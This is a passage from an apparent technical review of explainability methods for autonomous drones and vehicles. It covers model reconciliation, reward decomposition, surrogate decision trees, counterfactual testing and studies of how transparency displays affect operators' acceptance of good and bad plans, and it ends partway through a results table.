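For the supply drone, π* is the valley route. The operator who doesn't know about the wind calculates a cost of 18 + 2 = 20 for the ridge and 27 for the valley, and so expects the drone to take the ridge. Correcting the ridge's risk from 2 to 12 percent raises its cost in the operator's model to 30, which is higher than the valley's. If replacing one wrong number counts as one correction, the minimally complete explanation is "The wind raises the risk on the ridge to 12 percent."

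Now suppose that the operator also has both flight times wrong, at 14 minutes for the ridge and 22 for the valley. The wind correction is still a minimally complete explanation, but it may not survive what the operator learns later:

| What the operator has learned | Ridge | Valley | Route the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 14 + 2 = 16 | 22 + 2 = 24 | Ridge |
| The ridge's true risk | 14 + 12 = 26 | 22 + 2 = 24 | Valley |
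| The valley's true flight time as well | 14 + 12 = 26 | 25 + 2 = 27 | Ridge |
| The ridge's true flight time as well | 18 + 12 = 30 | 25 + 2 = 27 | Valley |

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that stays complete whatever further corrections the operator receives. In this example, it consists of the ridge's true risk and true flight time. An operator who will task the same drone for months has good reason to prefer it, even though it is longer.

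The software finds a minimally complete explanation by starting from the operator's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, replanning after each attempt. In tests on a simulated rover task with ten differences between the operator's model and the system's, one or two corrections were enough. In a logistics task with five differences, the explanation needed four or all five. The search can be slow. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

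In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission, where a robot inside a damaged building has a newer map than the commander outside. They first asked 22 people to play the robot and explain its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Those who could explain at any length mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations without being taught the theory.

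Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly, but the published accuracy figures cover only this group and don't show how well they would have done without one. Participants judged plans already on the screen, so the task didn't test whether they could predict one.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map. According to the theory they had nothing to ask about, but the theory assumes that operators can find the best plan in their own model as well as the planner can, and people often can't. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that the method assumes a perfectly rational human, but adds that studies have still found its explanations useful in many scenarios. If an operator has the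 right facts but cannot see what follows from them, a worked comparison of two plans would probably help more than another correction.

### Fuel, time and missions with no plan

Real missions involve quantities that change continuously, such as fuel, battery charge and time. Krarup and colleagues use a planning language that can express durations and amounts, so their method can answer questions such as why a vehicle refuels now rather than ten minutes later. But no algorithm can solve every planning problem with unrestricted numerical quantities. So the software may not be able to prove that a plan is optimal, which a complete explanation in model reconciliation requires. It can still compare the two best plans it has found.

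When a planner returns no plan, the result is harder to interpret, because the mission may be impossible or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a drone whose battery drains as it flies. Its method tests whether the system can reach the goal within a set bound, and can prove that no plan exists within that bound.

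An operator who learns that a mission is impossible still needs to know what to change. Suppose the supply drone's battery lasts 45 minutes, and the operator sets four goals: deliver the supplies, return to base, keep the risk of loss below 5 percent on each leg, and take off after nine o'clock. The valley route meets the risk limit, but the round trip takes 50 minutes. The ridge route takes 36 minutes round trip, but the risk of loss is 12 percent on each leg. Flying one leg by each route takes 43 minutes, but the ridge leg still breaks the risk limit.

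Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain such failures with minimal unsolvable subsets. These are sets of goals that the system cannot achieve together, but dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. Here the subset consists of delivery, return and the risk limit. The explanation omits the take-off time because it isn't part of the conflict. A minimal correction set lists what the operator would have to give up, and includes nothing unnecessary. Dropping any one of the three goals would be enough here, so the operator might give up the return and leave the drone at the outpost overnight.

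In one system, language models translate the operator's question into a formal one and the formal answer back into ordinary language, while specialised algorithms do the planning. Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the system also suggests some. The number of sets of goals that conflict can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a complicated mission may need a summary or a selection of them.

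Sarwar also applies model reconciliation to impossible missions. The software examines possible paths to the goal and looks for a group of constraints that cannot all be met together, but could be if any one were removed. It then uses that group to correct the operator's model. Another of Sarwar's methods identifies waypoints that any solution would have to pass and tests whether the system can reach them. A message such as "the drone cannot get beyond the second refuelling point" is much more useful to an operator than "no plan found".

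For an impossible mission, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe "excuses", which are changes to the starting facts that would make the mission possible, such as a fuller battery. They also describe formal certificates that prove the mission is impossible, but these can be so complicated that they are useful mainly to developers.

### When a model is wrong

Model reconciliation needs a description of what the operator believes, which software can't access directly. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the planner already had the operator's model, written in the same formal language as its own. In the search-and-rescue study, the researchers supplied the commander's map and so knew exactly what was wrong with it. A real operator's beliefs come from training, old missions and conversations with colleagues, and some may be too vague to write down. If the software's model of those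 beliefs is wrong, it may correct a mistake the operator never made and fail to correct an important one.

Contrastive replanning avoids this problem because the operator's question reveals what they expected. But it works only if the operator notices something odd and asks about it. An operator who expects the valley for the wrong reasons will ask nothing when the planner chooses it.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The system uses a user's question to infer how the user's model differs from the robot's. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model checks whether the robot knows the object, whether it can perform the action now, whether it has located the object, and whether a precondition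 is missing. The first mismatch it finds becomes the explanation. This method doesn't need a complete model of the user, but it covers only the failure the user asks about.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot doesn't open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open, the user can tell it that the drawer is closed, and the software then updates the model. In the original form of model reconciliation, corrections go only from the planner to the operator, which is a serious weakness when the planner is wrong.

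Suppose the supply drone's planner is using yesterday's forecast. The wind has since dropped, and the ridge's true risk is 2 percent, as the operator believes. The software will still find a difference and issue the correction that the risk is 12 percent. This correction accurately explains why the planner chose the valley, but it replaces the operator's true belief with a false one. Similarly, an accurate explanation of why the Watchkeeper drone WK006 pushed its nose down would have repeated its computer's error that the drone was on the ground.

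Operators who can overrule the planner can also replace a correct estimate with a mistaken one. Showing where the disputed number came from would help. If the explanation gives the time of the wind forecast along with the 12 percent, an operator who has just heard from a pilot on the ridge has a reason to request a new forecast before sending the drone.

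## How can a learned policy be made understandable?

Unlike a planner, a learned policy need not store a risk figure for the ridge that software could show the operator.

Suppose engineers train the supply drone by reinforcement learning in a simulator instead of giving it a planner. Each flight earns 80 points for the delivery, minus the total of minutes and risk points that the planner minimised. The drone tries both routes many times in varied weather. A neural network estimates the reward for each route, and after every flight the training algorithm moves the estimate for that route part of the way towards the reward received. If the estimate for the ridge is 60 and the flight earns 50, a learning rate of 0.1 changes the estimate to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. In the wind of the earlier example, the estimates settle near 53 for the valley and 50 for the ridge, so the drone takes the valley.

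On longer missions the drone makes many choices in a row, so each estimate has to include later rewards. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward if the drone takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. Some algorithms skip these estimates and train a network to output the action directly.

No single weight stands for wind or minutes, and even a small network with 8 inputs, 64 units in its middle layer and 4 outputs has 836 adjustable numbers. The operator can read the two Q-values, but they show only that the valley scores slightly higher, not whether time or risk is the reason.

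Gunning and Aha list three strategies for making a learned model understandable. Engineers can alter the network so that it learns features people can interpret, train a readable model from the start, or experiment on a finished model from outside and infer an approximate, readable version of it. The third is the easiest to apply to a system that an operator has already received.

### Saliency maps

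A saliency map is a heat map laid over the policy's input, such as a camera image. To make one, software can blur a small patch of the image, run the policy again, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every patch. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or mask whole objects.

If the ridge is bright on the supply drone's saliency map, then blurring the ridge changed the network's output. The map doesn't show which feature of the ridge mattered. The drone may have learned to recognise blowing snow as a sign of wind, or it may avoid anything white. These two policies would behave differently on a calm winter day, but their saliency maps could look the same.

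In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps and found 46 claims about what a game-playing policy was attending to. Of these, 40 also proposed an explanation of the policy's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind themselves. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap in the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. One trained policy's saliency map was bright around such a gap, which suggested that the policy had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the game whose state they could edit, and moved the gap sideways. If the policy was aiming at gaps, the same bright pattern should have followed the gap, but the pattern differed depending on where the gap was.

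In a second game, Amidar, the displayed score was bright on the saliency maps throughout play. Researchers tried resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it and making it count down. These changes made the policy play worse, to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. The researchers also measured enemies' brightness and found no substantial link with distance from the player, although enemies had seemed brighter when they were near.

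Blurring causes part of the problem because it produces images that the game could never display. The network's response to these images may be poor evidence of how it behaves in normal play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) examines robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. It ranks the inputs by how much they affect the outcome of the whole task, then checks the ranking by removing the top inputs and running the task again from the same start. Removal did more damage under this ranking (a score of 0.81) than under one based on the robot's immediate action (0.67) or a random one (0.28). The top-ranked inputs were necessary, but the robot seldom succeeded when it kept only those. This kind of ranking suits tasking better than an ordinary saliency map, since an operator cares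 more about whether the drone arrives than about its next movement.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition keeps the kinds of reward separate during training. The network learns one Q-value for each kind, and their sum is the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The supply drone has three kinds of reward:

| Kind of reward | Valley | Ridge | Valley minus ridge |
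|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Risk | −2 | −12 | +10 |
| Time | −25 | −18 | −7 |
| Total | 53 | 50 | +3 |

An operator can now see that the valley scores 7 points lower on time and 10 points higher on safety. This is a contrastive explanation, like the comparison of two plans, and it shows much of what a planner's cost formula would have shown.

Some systems have many kinds of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a computer game with more than ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation. The software adds up all the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 7 points, and finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Here, safety alone is enough. If the valley were also one point better on noise, the explanation would leave the noise out. The software then includes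 just enough disadvantages to show why the listed advantages were needed. In this example, it includes the time.

The separate values can mislead if each is trained as if the system would pursue only that kind of reward from then on, as in an earlier method called HRA. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, the system walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its component values predicted that it would collect both the treasure and some gold if it delayed, but its policy collected neither. A supply drone trained this way might show a time bar that assumes the fastest route from each point, even though the drone flies a slower, safer one.

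Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component according to the action that the whole policy would take next. They proved that each component converges to its correct value when the values fit in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, the networks' errors fell almost to zero.

Another example is a simulated lunar lander trained with shaping rewards, which are small intermediate rewards that help a system learn, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. The bars showed that these rewards governed nearly all of the lander's decisions, even close to the ground, where the penalty for crashing should have mattered most. An operator would want to know this before a mission, because the lander may behave badly wherever pursuing these rewards no longer leads to a safe landing.

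Even correctly learned bars are forecasts, so if the drone underestimates the wind in the valley, its risk bar for the valley will be too short. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out that the bars also omit timing. Its method instead divides expected reward by time step, which could show whether most of a supply drone's risk comes near the base, where a recovery crew can reach it, or near the outpost.

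Reward decomposition also requires a reward function with separate parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of an existing reward function so that it returns named components. Engineers could then run the finished policy in a simulator and total each component, without retraining. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes combining the bars with saliency to show lay users which inputs mattered to a particular bar.

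### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy, most often a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. If only the ridge's risk varies, a surrogate can match the supply drone's policy perfectly with one test, choosing the ridge if its risk is below 9 percent and the valley otherwise.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common way to train such a tree:

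1. Run the policy and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Train a tree to reproduce those choices.
3. Let the tree control the system in simulation, where its mistakes lead to situations missing from the recordings.
4. Look up what the original policy would do in those situations, add the answers to the data and train the tree again.

Researchers usually measure fidelity as the share of test situations in which the tree and the policy choose the same action. The score depends on which situations are tested. If they all come from windy days, a tree that always chooses "fly the valley" can have a fidelity of 100 percent, yet it will fail to match the policy on the first calm day. Engineers who have access to the policy can avoid this by adding simulated calm days to the test.

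A decision tree that closely matches a learned policy is often too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained trees to imitate policies for teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets. Trees trained on the drones' raw observations matched the policies in 78.2 percent of cases. With more meaningful inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, the match rose to 97.9 percent, but each drone's tree had about 1,800 decision points. Even at 97.9 percent, a tree would differ from the drone's policy on about four decisions in a mission of 200, and nothing would indicate which four.

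The trees contain 1,800 tests, too many to brief to an operator, but software can check them. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a formal model and calculated the probability that the drones would break various requirements. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3 percent, against a limit of 1 percent, and the drones met 16 of the 18 requirements. Simulations with the original neural networks gave results within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated values. An operator can use these results when tasking the drones without reading the trees, as long as the mission resembles the simulation's small grid world.

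A smaller tree matches the original policy somewhat less closely. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree to imitate a policy that switches connections in an electricity grid. The tree had 100 end points and chose the same action as the policy in 78.3 percent of test situations. Agreement rose to 99.9 percent when they counted a match anywhere in the top three choices. The difference may not matter much in a grid with several good options, but when a drone has only two routes, the second choice is the wrong one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures the tree's performance after each cut, so that engineers can see how much each simplification reduces performance.

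A decision tree can perform well without being faithful to the neural network it imitates. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a tree played the game Ms. Pac-Man better than the network it was imitating. This result runs against Gunning and Aha's description of decision trees as the most explainable models and the least accurate. Such a tree might make a good replacement for the network, but it is suspect as an explanation of the network because it must be choosing differently somewhere. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats learning a readable policy directly as a separate approach from imitating an unreadable one. If the tree performs well enough, the system can use it instead of the network, and fidelity no longer matters.

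In the same Ms. Pac-Man experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning were given the tree and asked to work out its action in some game situations. *ReShap* (2026) includes a similar exercise whose questions list values such as 15111.683 for "Feature 12". People can answer these questions by following the branches, without learning anything about the game. The questions are also about the tree's action, so a correct answer predicts the policy's action only where the tree and the policy agree.

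### Behaviour summaries

The difficulty with behaviour summaries is choosing which episodes to show from many hours of operation. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method, selects the moments when the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.

For the supply drone in the usual wind, the gap between the valley and the ridge is 53 − 50 = 3. In a storm that raises the ridge's risk to 40 percent and leaves the valley unchanged, the ridge is worth 80 − 40 − 18 = 22 and the gap is 31. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore choose the storm, and the clip would show the drone avoiding an obviously dangerous ridge, as almost any competent drone would. An operator learns more from seeing one day when the ridge's risk is 8 percent and another when it is 10, because the drone changes its route between them, but the gap on each day is only one point. The selection rule is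 better for checking whether the drone copes with dangerous moments than for finding the level of risk at which it changes route.

Clips also leave viewers to guess why the agent acts as it does. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds reward bars to a summary, so that viewers see the trade-off at each selected moment. However, it uses HRA to learn the bars. In a simulated motorway task, the HRA system learned about as well as an ordinary one, but good performance doesn't guarantee accurate bars, as the grid world shows.

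### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes part of the situation, such as the terrain, the weather or the load, and runs the policy again. The operator sees directly what the policy does in the changed situation, without relying on a surrogate or heat map.

Suppose an operator uses a simulator to find out when the supply drone with the learned policy will fly the ridge instead of the valley. The drone flies the valley when the ridge's risk is set to 12 percent, and the ridge when it is set to 3 percent. The second run rules out a fixed rule against the ridge, which fifty windy flights could not do. The drone flies the ridge again at 7.5 percent and the valley at 9.75 percent. After four runs, the operator knows that the drone switches somewhere between 7.5 and 9.75 percent, at least with this load and these flight times.

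Such tests can also check other explanations. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to seek diamonds in a survival game, another to collect as many items as it could and a third to avoid attacking monsters. Software then wrote explanations of the policies' behaviour. To score each explanation, the researchers had a language model derive five predictions from it, each about what the policy would do after a specific change to the game, and then ran the policy to check them.

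Explanations written by a language model without any testing had a near-perfect fluency score of 0.99, but only 14 percent of the predictions drawn from them came true. Predictions drawn from the raw results of several explanation tools did slightly better, at 20 percent. Kim and colleagues then broke each draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones before the operator would see them. To test a claim that the policy made a pickaxe to mine iron, for example, the software removed the iron from the game and checked whether the policy still made the pickaxe. This raised the share of correct predictions to 46 percent. When the language model reviewed its draft without running the policy, the share was only 18 percent, so the improvement seems to come from the tests. More than half the predictions still failed, though the result depends on which predictions the language model made.

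Charles River Analytics, a company in DARPA's programme, built causal models from experiments of this type. According to Gunning and Aha, its software added and removed concepts that people recognise, then recorded how this affected the system's choices.

Counterfactual tests can't cover every condition. Four runs can locate a threshold when only one number varies, but wind, load, darkness and battery charge together allow far more combinations than anyone can try, so somebody has to think of the combination that matters. The simulator also has to be realistic, since a drone that responds sensibly to simulated gusts may respond differently to real ones.

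### Policies that look ahead

Some learned systems also use an internal model of the world to try out actions before choosing one. They produce a look-ahead tree, in which each branch is a possible sequence of actions with its predicted result. Gunning and Aha count the ability to visualise such plans as an advantage over systems that map situations straight to actions, though the latter are simpler and ultimately perform better. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tried to combine the two approaches.

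The look-ahead tree, like a printout of a planner's search, is complete but far too long to read. Software can show the operator the chosen branch beside the best rejected one, which is close to the planner's comparison of two routes. But the scores at the ends of the branches often come from a neural network, and the operator can't see how it arrived at them. If the internal model leaves out turbulence behind the ridge, every branch will too.

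### Explaining underwater and surface vehicles

Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte, an Edinburgh company, have worked for several years on explanations for uncrewed marine vehicles. SeeByte's Neptune software decides which behaviour a vehicle performs, such as surveying an area, moving to the next point or avoiding an obstacle. Its decision model is largely deterministic and is not learned, but the researchers mostly treated it as a closed box so that the same methods could apply to a neural network. The work is therefore a useful trial of surrogates on a system that experts could check.

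Operators of underwater vehicles need explanations more than most because contact with the vehicles is slow and unreliable. An operator may see on the chart that a vehicle has begun to spiral upwards and not know why. MIRIAM, a chat program that runs beside SeeByte's chart display, lets the operator ask. According to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), operators who had the chat alongside the chart showed better awareness of the situation.

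The first explanations, in *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), came from an expert who watched videos of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was doing what it did. The researchers turned these reasons into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, the program compares the tree with the mission so far and lists the possible reasons, with a confidence level for each. For example, the vehicle might be spiralling up to fix its position by GPS or to reach a safe travelling depth of five metres, both with medium confidence (40 to 80 percent). Later in the mission, with more data, the program can confirm the GPS fix with high confidence. It can also explain why the vehicle is *not* fixing its position, for example because its rules forbid this on the way to the next point.

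This method works with any vehicle whose behaviour an expert can interpret. But the tree contains the expert's beliefs about Neptune, and the researchers did not report how often it matched Neptune's actual decisions. If the expert was wrong, the chat would repeat the mistake to every operator. The Patriot crews' beliefs about their system also came from training.

Later in 2018, *Explainable Autonomy*, by Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, tested how much such explanations should contain. The 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles. They watched three mission videos and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the explanations improved their understanding. Seven of them saw several brief reasons for each behaviour and gave a mean rating of 5.9. This was significantly higher than the 5.3 from the seven who saw several detailed reasons and the 5.0 from the seven who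 saw only the most likely reason, in detail.

In one video, the most likely reason changed as the mission went on. People who had seen only one reason got a different answer the second time they asked, whereas the others had seen both possibilities from the start. This supports showing more than one reason when the data are poor. The preference for brevity may apply only to experts, since these participants had already rated their understanding of such vehicles at 6.2 out of 7. The study measured how well people thought they understood, and none of them had to predict what a vehicle would do.

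The next version replaced the expert's tree with one learned from data. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) recorded the vehicle's state and active behaviour and trained a tree to predict the behaviour from the state. The path through the tree supplies the explanation. For example, if the vehicle starts avoiding an obstacle and the last test on the path was whether it had found one, the software records the behaviour, cause and time, and a language program turns them into a sentence. At that stage, they had tested the method only in simulation.

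A year later, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues measured the surrogate's fidelity in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023). They collected 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. Each record contained five facts about the vehicle, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. A decision tree with at most 15 end points predicted which of six behaviours was active with 90 percent accuracy. A neural network trained on the same data did no better, so the tree's simplicity does not explain its errors.

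The tree confused certain behaviours, and Gavriilidis and colleagues think this happened because the vehicle's software used some internal state that was not among the five facts they recorded. In one example, a vehicle had already begun its survey, but a field describing its progress had not changed, and the system produced a false explanation. An operator would have had no warning, because the false explanation was as fluent as the true ones.

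They also used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. In the same example, the tree used three facts to reach its answer, but the Shapley values attributed that answer only to the current objective. An operator given both explanations would have two different reasons for a behaviour the vehicle wasn't performing.

They then took two uncrewed boats to the Charles River in Boston. One carried out the mission while the other looked for obstacles and warned it. On 1,331 records from this trial, the tree was 99 percent accurate. The trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused in simulation, so this result does not show that the method works better on real water than in simulation. In the remaining errors, the tree confused surveying with moving to the next point, and the progress field was again the likely cause.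 Adding the missing state would probably improve the explanations more than a better algorithm would.

*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of three kinds of explanation on 21 people from robotics companies and universities. The participants watched simulated missions with a different vehicle controller and answered multiple-choice questions, each with three options, about events as they happened. They got 76 percent right with explanations of why the vehicle was acting as it was, 70 percent with explanations of why it was not doing something else, and 60 percent with answers to "what if" questions. Guessing would give 33 percent. But every participant had explanations and could also watch the video, so the comparison with guessing doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

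Different kinds of explanation helped with different questions. With "why" explanations, participants correctly answered every question about the vehicle's decisions, but only 47 percent of questions about where things were. With "why not" explanations, they correctly answered 78 percent of questions about location, but only 36 percent of those about the vehicle's internal state, which is close to guessing.

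In a second test, participants chose sentences written from experts' templates 70 percent of the time and sentences from a language model 15 percent of the time. Each question offered two template sentences and one from the language model, so someone choosing at random would have picked a template two times out of three. If we exclude the people who liked all the sentences or none, templates made up 82 percent of the choices. That is still more than chance would produce, which suggests a preference, but a weaker one than the raw figures suggest.

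*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, related work from Heriot-Watt, studied robots that fail to finish an inspection. Under some conditions, explanations that included the mission's history increased people's trust and confidence and helped them keep an accurate mental model.

For tasking, the "what if" answers are potentially the most valuable, even though they scored lowest in the 2024 study. The questions in that study were about the mission on the screen, while an operator would ask "what if" mainly to prepare for the next mission. In the 2023 system, a "what if" answer would come from the surrogate tree, not the vehicle's own software, and would be least reliable for conditions missing from the ten simulated missions. An operator with access to the simulator would therefore do better to change the conditions there and run the real software.

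## Does showing the reasoning behind a plan help operators judge it?

An operator who is shown a recommended plan has to accept it if it is good and reject it if it is bad. Researchers in the United States and Australia have tested whether operators do this better when the display also shows the system's reasoning, whereas many studies of explanations ask people how clear an explanation was or how much they trust the system. The researchers report results for good and bad plans separately, which matters because even an operator who accepts every plan gets all the good ones right.

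### Three levels of transparency

Much of this work uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Transparency here means how much of a system's goals, reasoning, forecasts and uncertainty its display shows the operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided this information into three levels, which the supply drone can illustrate:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions: "Fly to the outpost through the valley."
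- Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered: "The wind raises the risk on the ridge to 12 percent."
- Level 3 covers its forecasts and their uncertainty: "Arrival in 25 minutes, with a 2 percent chance of loss. The wind forecast is uncertain after noon."

They adapted the levels of transparency from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and project what will happen next. Unlike the steps in Endsley's theory, the levels don't have to build on one another, so an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

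Chen and colleagues also note that an operator who receives a recommendation can accept a bad plan (a form of misuse), reject a good one (a form of disuse), or rightly reject a bad plan and then replace it with another bad one.

They did not expect transparency to always raise trust. If a display reveals that a planner is unreliable, the operator should trust the planner less. They also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload unless designers presented it well.

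### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the software more, but their workload and response time did not increase.

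The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) describes a study in which greater transparency helped participants correctly accept and reject advice, and a similar study that replicated the result. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) had participants do another such task, defending a base with a team of different vehicles. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that those participants also used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning behind it, without taking longer or finding the work harder.

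Displaying uncertainty has had less consistent effects. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. This isn't a failure by Chen and colleagues' standard, since uncertainty is sometimes a good reason to trust a plan less.

Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment shows most clearly how seeing the reasoning behind a plan helps people judge it. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates had up to 25 seconds to choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and ease of detection, the weight given to each of these factors, and conditions along the route, such as rain. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time.

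Each participant completed 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how the software weighted the three factors. They completed another 100 with a fuller display that also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, which conditions it had taken into account, and how many points it had added or subtracted for each. If the software had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the fuller display, so a careful participant could catch the mistake.

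Here are the results for the 64 participants who saw no information about the software's confidence:

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad plans rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

At these rates, over 100 missions with 75 good plans and 25 bad ones, a typical participant rejected about 11 good plans with the basic display and 7 with the fuller one, and accepted about 7 bad plans with either. If rejecting a good plan wastes a few minutes and accepting a bad one loses a vehicle, the fuller display mainly prevented the less serious mistakes.

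A single measure of accuracy can hide this. Researchers often calculate sensitivity, written d′, which is meant to capture how well people tell good plans from bad, and bias, written c, which captures how readily they agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of good plans accepted and F is the share of bad plans accepted. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the averages in the table, d′ rises from 1.04 + 0.58 = 1.62 to 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95. (Tatasciore and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and then averaged, getting 1.79 and 2.18.) Sensitivity therefore improved, although participants rejected almost no more of the bad plans. Meanwhile, c fell from −0.23 to −0.36, which means a stronger tendency to agree.

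The basic display did not help much. Participants made the right choice in about 82 percent of missions with it, compared with 84 percent in 20 practice missions without any advice, though they took two seconds longer in practice. The practice missions may have been easier or harder, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that advice without reasons mainly saved time.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more experiments by the Australian group, with 73 and 88 students and advice that was right 80 percent of the time. The fuller display again led people to accept more good plans, but neither experiment showed a significant overall gain in sensitivity. The paper also pools these results with four of the group's earlier experiments. Across all six, people with the fuller display accepted more good plans and agreed with the software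 more readily, but did not reject more bad plans. Decisions were faster in the five experiments with suitable data on speed, and workload was lower in the five with data on workload.

The increase in correct acceptances is therefore well replicated, at least for this kind of task. The increase in correct rejections is less consistent, appearing in the two studies in the 2022 review but not in the pooled Australian experiments.

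Practice also seems to matter. In the second of the 2025 experiments, participants completed three blocks of 50 missions, and the order of the displays varied between participants. In the first block, those with the fuller display did no better than those with the basic one, but in the last block, those with the fuller display were faster and had higher sensitivity. Operators may need about a hundred missions before the extra information helps them, far more than a short briefing provides.

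### Why bad plans still get through

The reasons on the display usually come from the same model as the plan. If the supply drone's planner has missed strong gusts in the valley, level 1 will show the valley route, level 2 will give safety as the reason for choosing it, and level 3 will show a 2 percent chance of loss. The three levels will be consistent because they are all based on the same mistake. The operator can discover the mistake only by comparing the display with another source, such as a pilot's report, and a plausible reason may make that check seem unnecessary. Using a recommendation as a substitute for checking is called over-reliance.

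In at least one experiment, greater transparency led participants to reject fewer bad plans and made them worse at telling good plans from bad (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021, as described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft).

However, two US Army experiments show that showing operators the reasons for a suggestion can also reduce over-reliance. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats. When a possible hazard appeared on the route, software suggested a detour. Twelve of its 18 suggestions were good, and participants could recognise the six bad ones from their commander's messages, which reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

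The 60 participants in the first experiment saw hazards only on their current route, not on the detour. A third of them received suggestions without reasons, a third received reasons, and a third received reasons along with the age of the information, such as "6 hours". Out of six bad suggestions, they accepted on average:

| What participants saw about hazards | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of information |
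|---|---|---|---|
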